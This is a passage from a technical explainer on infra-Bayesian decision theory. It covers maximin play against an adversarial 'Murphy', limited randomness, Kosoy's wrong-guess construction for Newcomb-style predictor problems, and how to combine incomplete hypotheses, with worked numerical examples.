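The expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For p = 0.7 this equals 0.3 + 0.4q, so Murphy picks q = 0 and the agent gets 0.3. For p = 0.5 it equals 0.5 whatever q Murphy picks. The maximin value is therefore 1/2, and the agent reaches it with the single action of setting the coin to 0.5.

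The words "whatever b is" are essential because they make the agent's coin independent of Murphy's choice. If a designer writes only that the coin lands heads half the time, the credal set includes a distribution that gives probability 1/2 to the agent's heads with Murphy's tails, and 1/2 to the agent's tails with Murphy's heads. The coin is fair under this distribution, but the sides never match, so the value drops back to 0.

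### Coins that are only partly hidden

In repeated play, a hidden source may supply less than one fair toss per round, or Murphy may see some of the tosses. Game theorists have worked out what an agent can guarantee in such cases. They measure randomness by entropy, which for a coin that lands heads with probability p is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

A fair toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has about 0.5 bits.

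Gossner and Vieille, in *How to play with a biased coin?*, studied a player who uses pure strategies but can base them on a sequence of random events that only this player observes. This player is essentially Kosoy's agent with its hidden generator. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, simplified their proof and extended the result. Let J(h) be the highest reward the agent can guarantee in a single round with a mixed strategy of at most h bits of entropy. If the source supplies h bits per round, the average reward the agent can guarantee approaches J_cav(h) as the game gets longer, where J_cav is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below J.

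For matching pennies, J(0.5) is 0.11, because an agent that uses the 11% coin directly in every round guarantees only 0.11. The agent can guarantee more by saving randomness across rounds. Two rounds of the source contain as much entropy as one fair toss, so the agent can play almost fair tosses in half of the rounds and a fixed side in the other half. It then guarantees about 1/2 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of about 0.25. With h bits per round, where h is at most 1, the average is h/2.

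The agent divides the game into long blocks of rounds and uses the random events recorded in each block to generate nearly fair, nearly independent tosses for the next. It has no such tosses in the first block, but that block's effect on the average vanishes as the game gets longer. No strategy can guarantee a higher long-run average, because in every round an opponent can make the best reply to what he has seen so far, and the agent's actions can't be less predictable in total than the source that drives them.

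An earlier result by Neyman and Okada leads to the same figure. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* applies it to matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, where a player with 1 − ε bits of randomness per round can guarantee at most −ε on average. With rewards rescaled to 0 and 1, this bound is (1 − ε)/2.

This link between having little randomness and losing value is special to zero-sum games. In other repeated games, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), a player can't always profit from an opponent who has little randomness. The game against Murphy is zero-sum by definition, so the loss applies there in full.

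Valizadeh and Gohari also let the opponent see part of the source. The agent can then use only the entropy that remains given everything the opponent has seen. If the agent tosses a fair coin each round and each toss leaks with probability 0.4, it can guarantee an average payoff of 0.6/2 = 0.3, even without knowing which tosses leaked. If no tosses leak, the guaranteed average is the mixed value of 0.5, and if all leak, it is the pure value of 0.

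Most computers produce their "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) treats randomness as a limited resource and extends its analysis to such generators and to players with limited computing power. Under an incomplete hypothesis, an agent's pseudorandom draws are hidden only if nothing in the environment could work out the seed. They aren't hidden, for example, if the agent stores its program and seed in a file that others can read.

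### Best replies to a single distribution

In her early work on minimax forecasting, Kosoy proved that a mixed maximin strategy is a best reply to some single distribution in the credal set. In the proof, let σ* be a mixed maximin strategy, and let μ* be the distribution in K that Murphy would choose if he had to commit first. By the minimax theorem, no strategy earns more than V_mixed against μ*. But σ* earns at least V_mixed against every distribution in K, including μ*, so it earns exactly V_mixed against μ* and is a best reply to it.

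Her proposition also covers a mixture of two credal sets, where Murphy picks from K with probability p and from K′ with probability 1 − p. K′ then contains a distribution ν* that can replace the whole of K′ in the mixture, and every mixed strategy that was maximin before the replacement is still maximin after it.

In matching pennies, μ* is a fair toss of Murphy's penny. The agent's own fair toss is a best reply to it, but so is every other strategy, including "always heads", which guarantees nothing. A Bayesian who believed μ* would have no reason to prefer the fair toss. So knowing μ* isn't enough to find a strategy with a good guarantee.

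The proof fails for pure strategies because the two orders of play give different values. "Always heads" guarantees 0, but the agent's best reply earns at least 1/2 against any distribution Murphy chooses for the penny. "Always heads" is still the best reply to a penny that always shows heads, but it earns the most against that penny, and its guarantee of 0 is set by a penny that always shows tails.

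The result fails if we add a third action, "pass", with a guaranteed reward of 0.3. Passing is then the pure maximin action, because heads and tails each guarantee only 0. But whatever the probability that Murphy's penny shows heads, the better of heads and tails earns at least 0.5 on average, so passing is not the best reply to any distribution of the penny.

Passing does make sense if Murphy's penny can depend on the agent's. In an environment that shows tails after the agent's heads and heads after its tails, heads and tails both earn 0, so passing is the best action, with a payoff of 0.3. When Murphy sees the action first, his strategy assigns a distribution to each action. The pure maximin action is always a best reply to the strategy that gives each action its worst case.

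### Solving the game

In a one-off game with a short list of actions, the agent can find the pure value by computing f_M(a) for every action and taking the largest. Expected reward is linear in μ, so its minimum over a credal set with finitely many corners is reached at a corner. With 1,000 actions and 50 corners per credal set, the agent computes 50,000 expected rewards.

*Zero-sum games*, a set of course notes, includes a game in which the agent has two actions and Murphy has three.

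| | Left | Centre | Right | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom | 0 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

The pure value is −1, from playing Top. For the mixed value, let p be the probability of Top. The expected reward is 2p against Left, 7p − 2 against Centre and 5 − 6p against Right. The smallest of the three is highest when 2p = 5 − 6p, which gives p = 5/8 and a value of 1.25. Centre would give the agent 2.375 at that p, so Murphy doesn't use it.

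With more actions on both sides, the agent can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities p_1, …, p_n of the agent's actions and the guaranteed reward v:

maximise v subject to Σ_i p_i · r(i, j) ≥ v for every j, with all p_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i p_i = 1.

Here j runs over Murphy's options, or over the corners of K if the hypothesis restricts him. As *Zero-sum games* explains, the solver also produces a weight for each constraint, and these weights are Murphy's distribution μ*. In the example they are 3/4 on Left, 0 on Centre and 1/4 on Right.

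This gives a quick way to check a solution. The agent's strategy yields 1.25, 2.375 and 1.25 against Murphy's three options, so it guarantees 1.25. Against Murphy's distribution, Top yields 2 × 3/4 − 1/4 = 1.25 and Bottom yields 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, so no strategy can guarantee more.

If the agent has infinitely many actions, a best strategy may not exist. Suppose Murphy has two options. Action 1 earns 2 against the first and 0 against the second. For every k above 1, action k earns 1/k against the first and 1 − 1/k against the second. By playing action 1 with probability 1/3 and action k otherwise, the agent guarantees 2/3 − 2/(3k). A larger k brings this closer to 2/3, but no strategy guarantees 2/3 itself. Kosoy rules out such cases by requiring a compact set of actions and a continuous reward.

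Games with several moves are harder because a strategy has to specify an action for every situation the agent can distinguish. If both sides see everything, the agent can work backwards from the last move in time proportional to the size of the game tree, even with chance events. The same idea applies in environments with states.

When a game has both chance events and hidden information, finding the pure value can be very hard. Li and colleagues prove this with a game built from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target k. Take the list 3, 5, 6 and the target 7. Chance picks one of the three numbers, each with probability 1/3. The agent sees it and answers "in" or "out". Murphy, who sees neither the number nor the answer, then chooses between two payment rules:

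- Under rule A, the agent gets three times the number if it answered "in", and 0 if it answered "out".
- Under rule B, the agent gets 14 minus three times the number if it answered "in", and 14 if it answered "out".

A pure strategy is a choice of which numbers are "in". If these add up to s, the expected reward is s under rule A and 14 − s under rule B. No choice gives a sum of 7, which would guarantee 7. The closest sums are 6 and 8, and both guarantee 6. A list of 50 numbers has more than 10¹⁵ pure strategies. Deciding whether the pure value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for such games, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

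The mixed value of the same game is easy to find. If the agent answers "in" with probability 1/2 for each number, the expected sum is (3 + 5 + 6)/2 = 7, and the agent guarantees 7 under both rules. Probabilities can vary continuously, so the agent doesn't have to search for an exact combination. More generally, Li and colleagues point out that linear programming finds optimal mixed strategies in polynomial time if both players remember everything they have seen and done.

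However, finding the mixed strategy that needs the least randomness can be hard. The strategies that guarantee a given reward form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the one with the lowest entropy is at a corner. The number of corners can grow exponentially, and Valizadeh and Gohari note that minimising entropy over a polytope is NP-hard in general.

### Which value to use

A designer can choose between the two values in four steps:

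1. Compute both values where this is feasible. If they are equal, a pure strategy is enough.
2. If they differ, go through everything the hypothesis leaves to Murphy and ask whether it could depend on the result of the agent's draw. Check for opponents who watch the agent, readable logs and predictors.
3. If it could, use the pure value. If it couldn't, write the independence into the hypothesis and use the mixed value.
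4. If only some draws leak, and the designer knows how often, include the leak in the hypothesis and compute the value again.

A random draw can also lose its secrecy over time. Li and colleagues mention security games in which the defender rarely changes its policy, so the attacker effectively faces a pure strategy. For example, if a guard picks a patrol route at random once a year, an attacker will know the route after the first few weeks. Li and colleagues add that pure strategies are easier to predict and verify, which may matter more than a higher guarantee in a safety-critical system.

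Matching pennies with the option to pass shows why step 2 matters. A fair toss guarantees 0.5 if it is hidden from Murphy but 0 if Murphy sees it, while passing guarantees 0.3 either way. If Murphy sees the toss with probability α, tossing guarantees (1 − α)/2, so the agent should toss if α is below 0.4 and pass if it is above.

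## Modelling predictors: Murphy guesses and pays for mistakes

Some environments contain a predictor whose forecast of the agent's choice affects the agent's reward. Decision theorists often call this predictor Omega. As Kosoy told Filan, an agent can't fully model an Omega that predicts it accurately, because each would have to predict the other, and an agent that knew the forecast could do the opposite. An incomplete hypothesis avoids this loop by letting Murphy choose Omega's forecast, but the agent makes poor choices if that is the only change.

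### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1 and an opaque box. It can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor, Omega, has already predicted the choice. It put 10 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

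| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends two-boxing, which adds 1 whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it. That action is one-boxing, because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full. If Omega is accurate, one-boxers leave with 10 and two-boxers with 1.

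Plain maximin leads to two-boxing, as causal decision theory does. Suppose the hypothesis consists of the table above and lets Murphy choose the prediction. He then leaves the opaque box empty whatever the agent does, so one-boxing guarantees 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1. The hypothesis omits the most important regularity, that Omega's predictions come true.

### The wrong-guess reward

Kosoy's construction adds this regularity through the rewards:

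1. Whenever Omega would predict what the agent does in some situation, Murphy makes a guess instead. The agent can't see the guess.
2. The game continues as if Omega had made that prediction.
3. If the situation arises and the agent does what Murphy guessed, it gets the ordinary reward.
4. If the situation arises and the agent does something else, it gets a very large reward.

This wrong-guess reward is also called the Nirvana trick, because the agent enters a state of bliss when Murphy guesses wrong. With a reward of 1,000, Newcomb's problem becomes the following game.

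| | Murphy guesses one-boxing | Murphy guesses two-boxing | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Murphy always guesses correctly, so the maximin choice is to one-box, which guarantees 10. The agent never collects the 1,000, which is there only to make wrong guesses worse for Murphy than correct ones.

The guess has to stay hidden from the agent, because an agent that saw it could always do the opposite and collect 1,000. The hypothesis would then guarantee the agent a reward that no real Omega gives.

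The less often the agent gets a chance to prove a guess wrong, the larger the reward must be. In the game above, 10 would be enough. But if a wrong guess would otherwise lower the agent's payoff by 9, and the situation that tests the guess arises with probability 0.001, the reward has to be about 9,000 to deter Murphy.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a post in Kosoy and Appel's series on infra-Bayesianism, compares two ways to set the reward. An infinite reward deters Murphy however small the chance of a test, but it complicates the mathematics. The other option gives the agent the highest ordinary reward, 1, in every later round. This fits better with learning theory, but it is too weak to deter Murphy if the test is very unlikely or far in the future.

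### Repeated counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, a designer could leave out Murphy's guess and state directly that the opaque box is full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing. The designer can't do this when Omega responds to something the agent would have done but never gets to do.

Counterfactual mugging is such a problem. In each round Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent to pay 0.1. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent a prize of 1, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that before the toss, agents following these theories would commit to paying if they could, but they need some external way to do so.

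Kosoy's version of a round runs through these states:

1. Murphy guesses either that the agent will pay or that it will refuse.
2. The coin lands heads or tails, each with probability 1/2.
3. After tails, the agent receives 1 if Murphy guessed that it would pay, and 0 otherwise. The round ends without testing the guess.
4. After heads, the agent pays or refuses. If Murphy guessed correctly, the reward is −0.1 for paying and 0 for refusing.
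5. If Murphy guessed wrongly, the agent gets an extra 2, so the reward is 1.9 for paying and 2 for refusing.

The agent observes only its reward and whether Omega asks for payment. After each round, the game returns to the first state and Murphy guesses again. The expected rewards per round are as follows.

| | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
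| Agent pays | ½ · 1 + ½ · (−0.1) = 0.45 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Agent refuses | ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 | 0 |

The pure maximin policy is to pay, which guarantees 0.45 per round. An accurate Omega gives a paying agent the same average.

Kosoy adds that the coin doesn't have to be random. Omega could use the result of a calculation that the agent can't finish in time, such as a distant digit of π. The agent can't distinguish such digits from coin tosses, so the same hypothesis applies.

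### Why the agent has to use a pure strategy

The maximin value above assumes that Murphy can foresee the agent's action. Suppose instead that the agent could pay with probability p, using a coin that Murphy can't see. Its expected reward per round would be

½ + ½ · [−0.1p + 2(1 − p)] = 1.5 − 1.05p if Murphy guesses "pays", and

½ · 1.9p = 0.95p if Murphy guesses "refuses".

The two are equal at p = 0.75, where the agent appears to guarantee 0.7125, compared with 0.45 from always paying. But this figure depends on imagined rewards for Murphy's wrong guesses. Murphy can only guess "pays" or "refuses", so an agent that randomises will sometimes prove him wrong. The wrong-guess reward adds 0.25 to the agent's expected total if he guesses "pays" and 0.75 if he guesses "refuses". Against a real Omega that foresaw every draw, the agent would never receive this reward and would earn only 0.75 ×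 0.45 = 0.3375 per round.

A larger reward for wrong guesses makes the error worse. In Newcomb's problem with a reward of 1,000, an agent that tosses a fair coin appears to guarantee an expected payoff of 500.5, although no outcome of the real problem is worth more than 11.

The designer therefore has to use the pure value if Omega can foresee the agent's coin flip, and a different hypothesis if it can't.

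### Predictors that make mistakes

To model an imperfect Omega, Kosoy adds noise to Murphy's guess after he has made it. The noisy version determines what is in the opaque box, but the original guess determines whether Murphy was wrong. If the noise leaves the guess unchanged with probability α, Murphy still guesses correctly, and the guaranteed rewards are

10α for one-boxing and α + 11(1 − α) = 11 − 10α for two-boxing.

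With α = 0.9, one-boxing guarantees 9 and two-boxing guarantees 2. The two guarantees are equal at α = 0.55, and below that the agent should take both boxes. Counterfactual mugging has the same threshold, because the agent again gives up a tenth of what it can gain from an accurate prediction.

An agent that one-boxes will sometimes find the box empty and receive 0 instead of 1,000. The noise also keeps this outcome from refuting the agent's beliefs, because the noisy hypothesis already includes errors by Omega at a known frequency.

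### Predictors that forecast probabilities

Now suppose the agent does have a hidden coin, and Omega forecasts the probability p_t that it will one-box in round t. Omega then fills the opaque box with probability p_t. A forecast of 0.7 allows for both choices, so only a long record of choices can show that the forecasts are bad.

Kosoy measures this with an imaginary gambler who bets against Omega. In every round the gambler bets that the agent will one-box. He loses 1 if it two-boxes and wins 1/p_t − 1 if it one-boxes. If p_t is the true probability, his expected gain is

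p_t · (1/p_t − 1) − (1 − p_t) = 0.

In the long run, the gambler profits only if Omega's forecasts of one-boxing are too low. The agent therefore gets one hypothesis for each whole number n, under which the gambler's total winnings never exceed n. Murphy may choose any forecasts that keep the winnings within this limit.

Suppose the agent always one-boxes and n = 100. The gambler wins at least 0.111 each time Murphy forecasts 0.9 or less, so Murphy can make at most 900 such forecasts in the whole game. The same reasoning applies to any level below 1, so the agent's average reward approaches 10. If the agent always two-boxes, the gambler never wins, so Murphy can forecast 0 in every round and the agent gets 1 per round.

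However, a gambler with unlimited credit can reject an accurate Omega. If the agent tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to one-box, forecasts of 0.5 are perfect, but the gambler's winnings still rise or fall by 1 each round. This random walk eventually exceeds any limit, so every hypothesis in the family would be false.

The problem disappears if the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and never stakes more than he has. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair bets, the probability that his capital ever reaches n is at most 1/n when the forecasts are accurate. The test still protects an agent that always one-boxes. If the gambler stakes half his capital each time, his capital grows by at least 5.6% with each forecast of 0.9 or less, so a limit of 1,000 allows at most 127 such forecasts.

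For other problems with predictors, Kosoy replaces the gambler's bet that the agent will one-box with a bet that it will follow the best policy for that problem.

### Does the large reward change the problem?

An obvious objection is that Kosoy has solved a different problem, because an agent that one-boxes after Omega has predicted two-boxing gets 0 in Newcomb's problem but 1,000 in her game.

Kosoy replies that we should judge the agent by what it earns. If it plays the problem repeatedly against an accurate Omega, it learns to one-box and earns 10 per round. An observer has to admit that this is rational behavior, whatever the agent believes about wrong guesses. In her view, there is no objective fact about what would happen if a perfect predictor made a mistake. If Omega did make one and the agent received 0, the agent would learn that its hypothesis was false.

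Newcomb's problem alone is a weak test of this reply, because ordinary learners can also learn to one-box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that in most versions of the problem, Omega predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. If the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is then an ordinary decision process. With a perfect Omega, one-boxing always gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing always gives a reward of 1, so a learner that tracks average rewards will find the better action. In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified reinforcement learners learned the actions with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

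Results change when Omega responds to the agent's policy, including its odds, instead of the action it draws. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI systems, whose odds may be predictable to anyone who knows their source code. In their example, self-driving cars in a trial each choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving, and the results may favour careful driving. But once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, those drivers may cut them off more often.

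Suppose Omega fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. A value-based learner estimates the average reward of each action and increasingly picks the action with the higher estimate. At p = 0.95, one-boxing averages 9.5 and two-boxing 10.5. At p = 0.05, the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. Two-boxing averages 1 more at every p, so the learner moves towards it and ends up with 1 per round, although one-boxing every time would earn 10.

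Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, which means that it uses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down, and that its probability of choosing an action with the highest estimate approaches 1. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring too early can keep one-boxing, because it no longer gathers accurate estimates for two-boxing.

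Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death goes to the other one. Death predicts the agent's policy and picks a city accordingly. The only ratifiable policy chooses each city with probability 1/2. A learner that almost always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't converge to that policy, so it can't converge to any policy.

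Counterfactual mugging is a better test of Kosoy's reply than the usual Newcomb's problem. Paying when Omega asks lowers the reward by 0.1, and the prizes depend on the policy, not on that particular payment, so a value-based learner learns to refuse and earns 0 per round. An agent that learns Kosoy's hypothesis pays and earns 0.45, so the wrong-guess reward does affect earnings here.

But an ordinary learner can match this if it compares whole policies. It could pay for a thousand rounds, refuse for another thousand, and compare the averages. It would find that paying averages 0.45 and refusing averages 0, without imagining any rewards for wrong guesses. The drawback is the number of policies to try, which exceeds a million with two actions in each of 20 situations. Kosoy expects that an agent whose hypotheses reflect the structure of the problem would need much less data than one that learns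 by pure trial and error.

### Comparison with other decision theories

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected that the agent looks like an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to Omega making a mistake. According to the reply, this is true in Newcomb's problem but not in others. Counterfactual mugging is one exception, because an evidential decision theorist would refuse to pay.

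XOR blackmail is another example. In the version in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay.

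Evidential decision theory recommends paying because payment is evidence that there are no termites, even though paying doesn't remove any. An owner with a policy of paying receives the letter 99% of the time, for an expected cost of $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. An owner who refuses has an expected cost of $10,000, so refusing is the maximin policy with Murphy guessing.

| | Causal | Evidential | Maximin with Murphy guessing | Best policy against an accurate predictor |
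|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Functional decision theory also recommends the best policy in all three problems. An agent that follows it chooses as if setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere, including in Omega's simulation. The theory is closely related to updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything.

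This is hard to define exactly. The agent has to start from an objective description of the world, find every part that is "logically correlated" with its own decision, and work out what would happen if those parts changed together. Kosoy holds that nobody has found a rigorous definition that handles all the standard problems. In her approach, the hypothesis already specifies what follows from each guess, so the agent doesn't have to search the world for copies of itself. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the result as an approximation to functional decision theory that a programmer can run in a learning agent.

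*Belief functions and decision theory* proves a precise version of the link. Let S be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's policy π as well as to its actions, let U be the agent's utility, and let Θ be the hypothesis constructed from S with an infinite wrong-guess reward. Then

argmax_π inf_{e ∈ S} E_{π,e}[U] = argmax_π E_{Θ(π)}[U],

where inf is the greatest lower bound, and E_{Θ(π)} is the worst-case expectation under Θ. If S contains a single environment, the agent does exactly what updateless decision theory recommends. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. The post also admits that such an analysis is in a sense "cheating", because it gives the agent the right hypothesis from the start.

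### An agent that already knows the game

Aryal and colleagues ran an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with the payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1. Their agent may randomise, and it one-boxes with a probability p that it chooses itself. The environment receives this policy as well as the action. A predictor with accuracy α then predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor thus predicts one-boxing with probability p, and one with α = 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected reward is

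10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below it. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it.

However, the agent didn't have to learn any of this. Its model of the environment contains the full reward matrix and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues state that "there is nothing to be learned". The agent computes the expected reward of each policy on a list and picks the best. The formula for expected reward already links the prediction to the policy, so the agent doesn't need a wrong-guess reward. The experiment confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn that a predictor exists.

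A value-based learner that received only rewards from the same environment would do worse. At α = 0.9, two-boxing still appears to earn 1 more than one-boxing, whatever the learner's current policy. If the learner converges, it therefore converges to two-boxing and earns 2 per round, whereas always one-boxing earns 9. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids this because it has a model of how the predictions depend on its policy.

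To learn the game, an agent would have to start with several hypotheses, for example one for each possible accuracy, and use its observations to choose between them. If it one-boxed in 100 rounds and found the box full in 90 of them, that would fit an accuracy of 0.9, but it would also fit a box that Omega fills 90% of the time whatever the agent does. In that case, two-boxing would be better. The agent would also have to try two-boxing to tell these possibilities apart.

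### When a wrong guess can go untested

The wrong-guess reward can deter Murphy only if the agent has a chance to prove him wrong. In one version of transparent Newcomb (Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent), Omega puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box on seeing it full, for a reward of 10.

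But Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes. The second box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full one and Murphy's guess is never tested. The agent gets 1 if it takes both boxes and 0 if it takes only the second, so the maximin value is 1 instead of 10. Under this hypothesis, the agent also has no reason to prefer one-boxing over two-boxing in front of a full box, because it always expects an empty one.

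The construction does work if we reverse the condition, so that Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, which earns 11. If Murphy guesses that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the agent sees it empty, takes only that box, and proves him wrong.

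*Belief functions and decision theory* gives a rule for telling such cases apart. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. It causes trouble if the agent has to accept less in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of it.

The formal condition is called pseudocausality. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal if everything that can happen under π is compatible with following π*. Transparent Newcomb with a full-box condition is not pseudocausal. Suppose π* one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, while π always two-boxes. Under π, the agent only ever sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as π* would, but π earns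 1 and π* earns 10.

The post proves that, for pseudocausal problems, the optimal result in the game against Murphy converges to the optimal result in the original problem as the agent gives more weight to later rounds. It also proves that policies that are optimal in the game in this limit are optimal in the original problem. Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus are all pseudocausal.

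In Death in Damascus, the agent needs a coin that Death can't see. Suppose survival is worth 10 and using the coin reduces utility by 1. Going straight to either city guarantees 0, because Murphy guesses correctly. Using the coin guarantees an expected utility of ½ · 10 − 1 = 4. The designer can make using the coin a separate action, so the agent's strategy is still pure.

### Repairs for transparent Newcomb

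A small amount of noise makes transparent Newcomb pseudocausal. Suppose Omega fills the second box with probability 0.01 even when it predicts two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty now has a 1% chance per round of disproving a wrong guess. If the agent receives a reward W when it disproves a guess, a wrong guess gives it 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · W in expectation, while a correct guess gives it 10. Murphy therefore guesses correctly if W is above 901.

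Repetition has a similar effect, even without a huge reward. If Murphy guesses wrongly in each of 500 rounds, and each guess has a 1% chance of being tested, the probability that none is tested is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the first test ends the game in the agent's favour, wrong guesses soon stop being worthwhile for Murphy.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* builds this into the mathematics by treating a wrong guess as a contradiction. The agent minimises a loss L between 0 and 1, and Murphy tries to maximise it. When the agent contradicts a guess, that branch of the game stops and its probability disappears. The remaining probabilities θ(x) may therefore add up to less than 1, and the expected loss is

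E_θ[L] = Σ_x θ(x) · L(x).

The missing probability adds no loss, so a wrong guess is as good for the agent as the best possible outcome. In the post's version of counterfactual mugging, the prize is $10,000 and the payment is $100. The losses are 0 for winning the prize, 0.990 for getting nothing and 1 for paying.

| | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
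| Agent pays | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | ½ · 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | ½ · 0 = 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays, as before, and the designer no longer has to choose how large the reward for a wrong guess should be. This partly answers the objection about changed payoffs, because the hypothesis contains no invented reward. But Murphy still has to avoid wrong guesses because they are good for the agent, and the approach still fails on transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega.

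*Belief functions and decision theory* handles the perfect version by making the reward infinite and letting the test have an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than any positive real number. Even that chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy. The post leaves out the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver can't remember whether he has already passed an exit, because its framework assumes that agents remember their history.

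## Combining several hypotheses and updating on what is observed

An agent that faces an Omega of unknown accuracy, or a city with an unknown demand for trips, has to hold many incomplete hypotheses and learn from observations which to rely on. Combining the hypotheses is easy, but updating them is harder.

### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

The agent gives each hypothesis an ordinary probability, and Murphy plays within each one. Suppose the hypotheses are credal sets H_1, …, H_n with prior weights w_1, …, w_n, which add up to 1. Their mixture is the set

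{w_1·μ_1 + … + w_n·μ_n : μ_1 ∈ H_1, …, μ_n ∈ H_n}.

Murphy picks one distribution from each set, but the prior determines how much each pick counts. On AXRP, Kosoy described two equivalent ways to use the mixture. The agent can treat it as one large credal set, or it can find the worst case within each hypothesis and average the results:

min_{μ ∈ mixture} E_μ[r] = Σ_i w_i · min_{μ ∈ H_i} E_μ[r].

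The two agree because expected reward is linear and Murphy's pick from one set doesn't limit his pick from another.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The share of red balls is between 0.4 and 0.6 under the hypothesis Even, and between 0.7 and 0.9 under Heavy. The prior gives 0.75 to Even and 0.25 to Heavy. The lowest share in the mixture is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475, and the highest is 0.675. The bet is valued at the lowest share, so it is worth $47.50, which is also the weighted average of its values under Even ($40) and Heavy ($70).

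A union combines the distributions from both sets without weights, so Murphy picks the hypothesis as well as the distribution. The union's convex hull contains every share from 0.4 to 0.9, and the bet is worth only $40. An agent offered a certain $45 instead of the bet would take the $45 under the union and the bet under the mixture. If the prior gave Heavy 0.75 instead of 0.25, the bet would be worth $62.50 under the mixture but still $40 under the union.

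A designer should use a mixture if they have reasonable odds for the hypotheses, and can use a union if they have none. Aryal and colleagues let their agent nest one inside the other. In their trap experiment, the agent's belief was a union of "safe" and "risky", each of which was a weighted mixture over the two possible arrangements of the levers.

The choice between a union and a mixture matters most when one hypothesis leaves everything to Murphy. Suppose every action guarantees only 0 under that hypothesis. In a union, every action is then worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. In a mixture, the hypothesis adds the same amount to every action's value, so it doesn't change their ranking. With a weight of 0.05 on it and 0.95 on Even, the bet is worth $38 and a promise of $30 is worth $28.50, so the agent still prefers the bet.

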